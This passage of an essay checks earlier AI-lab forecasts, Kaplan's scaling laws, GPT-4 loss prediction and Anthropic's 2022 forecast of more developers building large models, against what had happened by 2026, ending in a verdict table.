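The accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss supports the method of extrapolating from smaller models more than it supports the 2020 formula. Kaplan and colleagues' compute law had no term for a minimum loss, and OpenAI fitted new constants for GPT-4. Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that the laws might break down near 10,000 petaflop/s-days because models would have learned all they reliably could from text. That suggestion looks wrong, since Grok 4 used almost 600 times that much compute, though not all of it on text prediction, and the loss of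 OpenAI's models was still falling in 2026.

OpenAI also tried to predict a specific ability, how often GPT-4 would solve a selected group of programming problems. Its forecast, based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was fairly accurate. But OpenAI's GPT-4 report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anthropic had described this difficulty of predicting specific abilities in 2022.

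A law that predicts loss from compute also can't predict loss in a given year. For example, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures from Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

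Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated progress in 2026. The newer slope is less certain, because there are only 13 models in all and the first line covers most of the period. All the losses were measured on text from OpenAI's codebase, so a company that trained on more or better code could improve faster on this test than on ordinary writing.

The largest gap in the 2020 scaling laws is that they don't cover what happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal pretraining loss, the quantity the laws predict. Yet o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, in large part because of reinforcement learning. On the scale that Ho and Denain built, o3 is 0.74 units ahead. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on average, so o3's lead equals about 16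 months of progress at the frontier.

Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws did not include a variable for reinforcement learning or for how much a model writes before it answers. A developer in 2020 could have used the laws to predict the loss of o3's base model, but could not have predicted what the later training added.

Since reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an updated version of Ho and Denain's scale, has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently driven by reasoning models.

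Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, so the two coincide only roughly. In simulations without any acceleration, Ho and Denain's detection method still detected one 38% of the time on average. Several measures agree, so a false positive is unlikely here, but there is little reason to rely on the exact date.

Loss remains useful for its original purpose, forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Kaplan still recommends it for that. Pachocki goes further and describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is consistent with that view, since both models had the same base, but it also shows how much ability can remain unused in a base model.

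### More organisations building large models

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made the clearest forecast by any of the lab researchers. They wrote that the next few years would see "a proliferation of actors building ever-larger models", with strong motives to deploy them. They gave no number or deadline, so the forecast is easy to satisfy, but it can be compared with their list of developers of language models with between 100 and 530 billion parameters. The developers listed are OpenAI, AI21 Labs, Baidu, DeepMind, Google, Huawei, Inspur, Naver, and Microsoft with Nvidia. The list excludes models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

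The forecast was right at that scale. Meta, Mistral, Cohere, Alibaba and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi have since released models that would have qualified for the list, as has BigScience, an international research collaboration that trained its model on a French public supercomputer. Access has widened even more. In early 2022 the largest freely downloadable language model had 20 billion parameters, according to Ganguli and colleagues. Llama 3.1, which Meta released two and a half years later, has 405 billion.

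The group of leading developers did not grow in the same way. Epoch AI's estimates of their compute use cover five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI business. Only OpenAI and Google's two laboratories, which have since merged, were on the 2022 list. Newcomers therefore joined the leading group, but most of the companies that had matched GPT-3 within two years did not stay in it. The five are not a complete count of developers with advanced models. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI also had to search Chinese leaderboards, and it could estimate the compute of several models only from their scores.

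Ganguli and colleagues named cost as a barrier but underestimated how quickly it would rise. They estimated that a leading model cost between $1 million and $10 million, far less than the $5 billion spent building the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They reasoned that universities could therefore have the infrastructure for models well beyond the frontier of the day. A $500 million training run is still a tenth of the collider's price. But if costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a single run would cost as much as the collider in less than two years, and it would produce one model, whereas physicists can use the collider for decades.

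### Verdicts

| Measurement | Implied for 2026 | What happened | Did the authors forecast it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2018 | 2 × 10^11 to 10^13 petaflop/s-days | About 6 × 10^6 in the largest known run | Not to 2026; Brockman forecast five years | Far too high |
| Cost limits, 2018 and 2022 | An end to the 3.4-month doubling | Growth slowed to fivefold a year, well below the spending limits | Yes | Right about the break, for partly the wrong reason |
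| Algorithmic efficiency, 2020 | A further 50-fold gain since 2019 | Mostly faster gains elsewhere, many of them dependent on scale | No, they declined to | Right direction, probably too slow |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Loss keeps falling predictably with compute | OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss; later training added abilities the laws did not cover | Yes, for loss | Good for loss, incomplete for ability |
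| Number of developers, 2022 | Many more organisations with large models | Many at GPT-3's scale, few at the very top | Yes, without a number or date | Mostly right |
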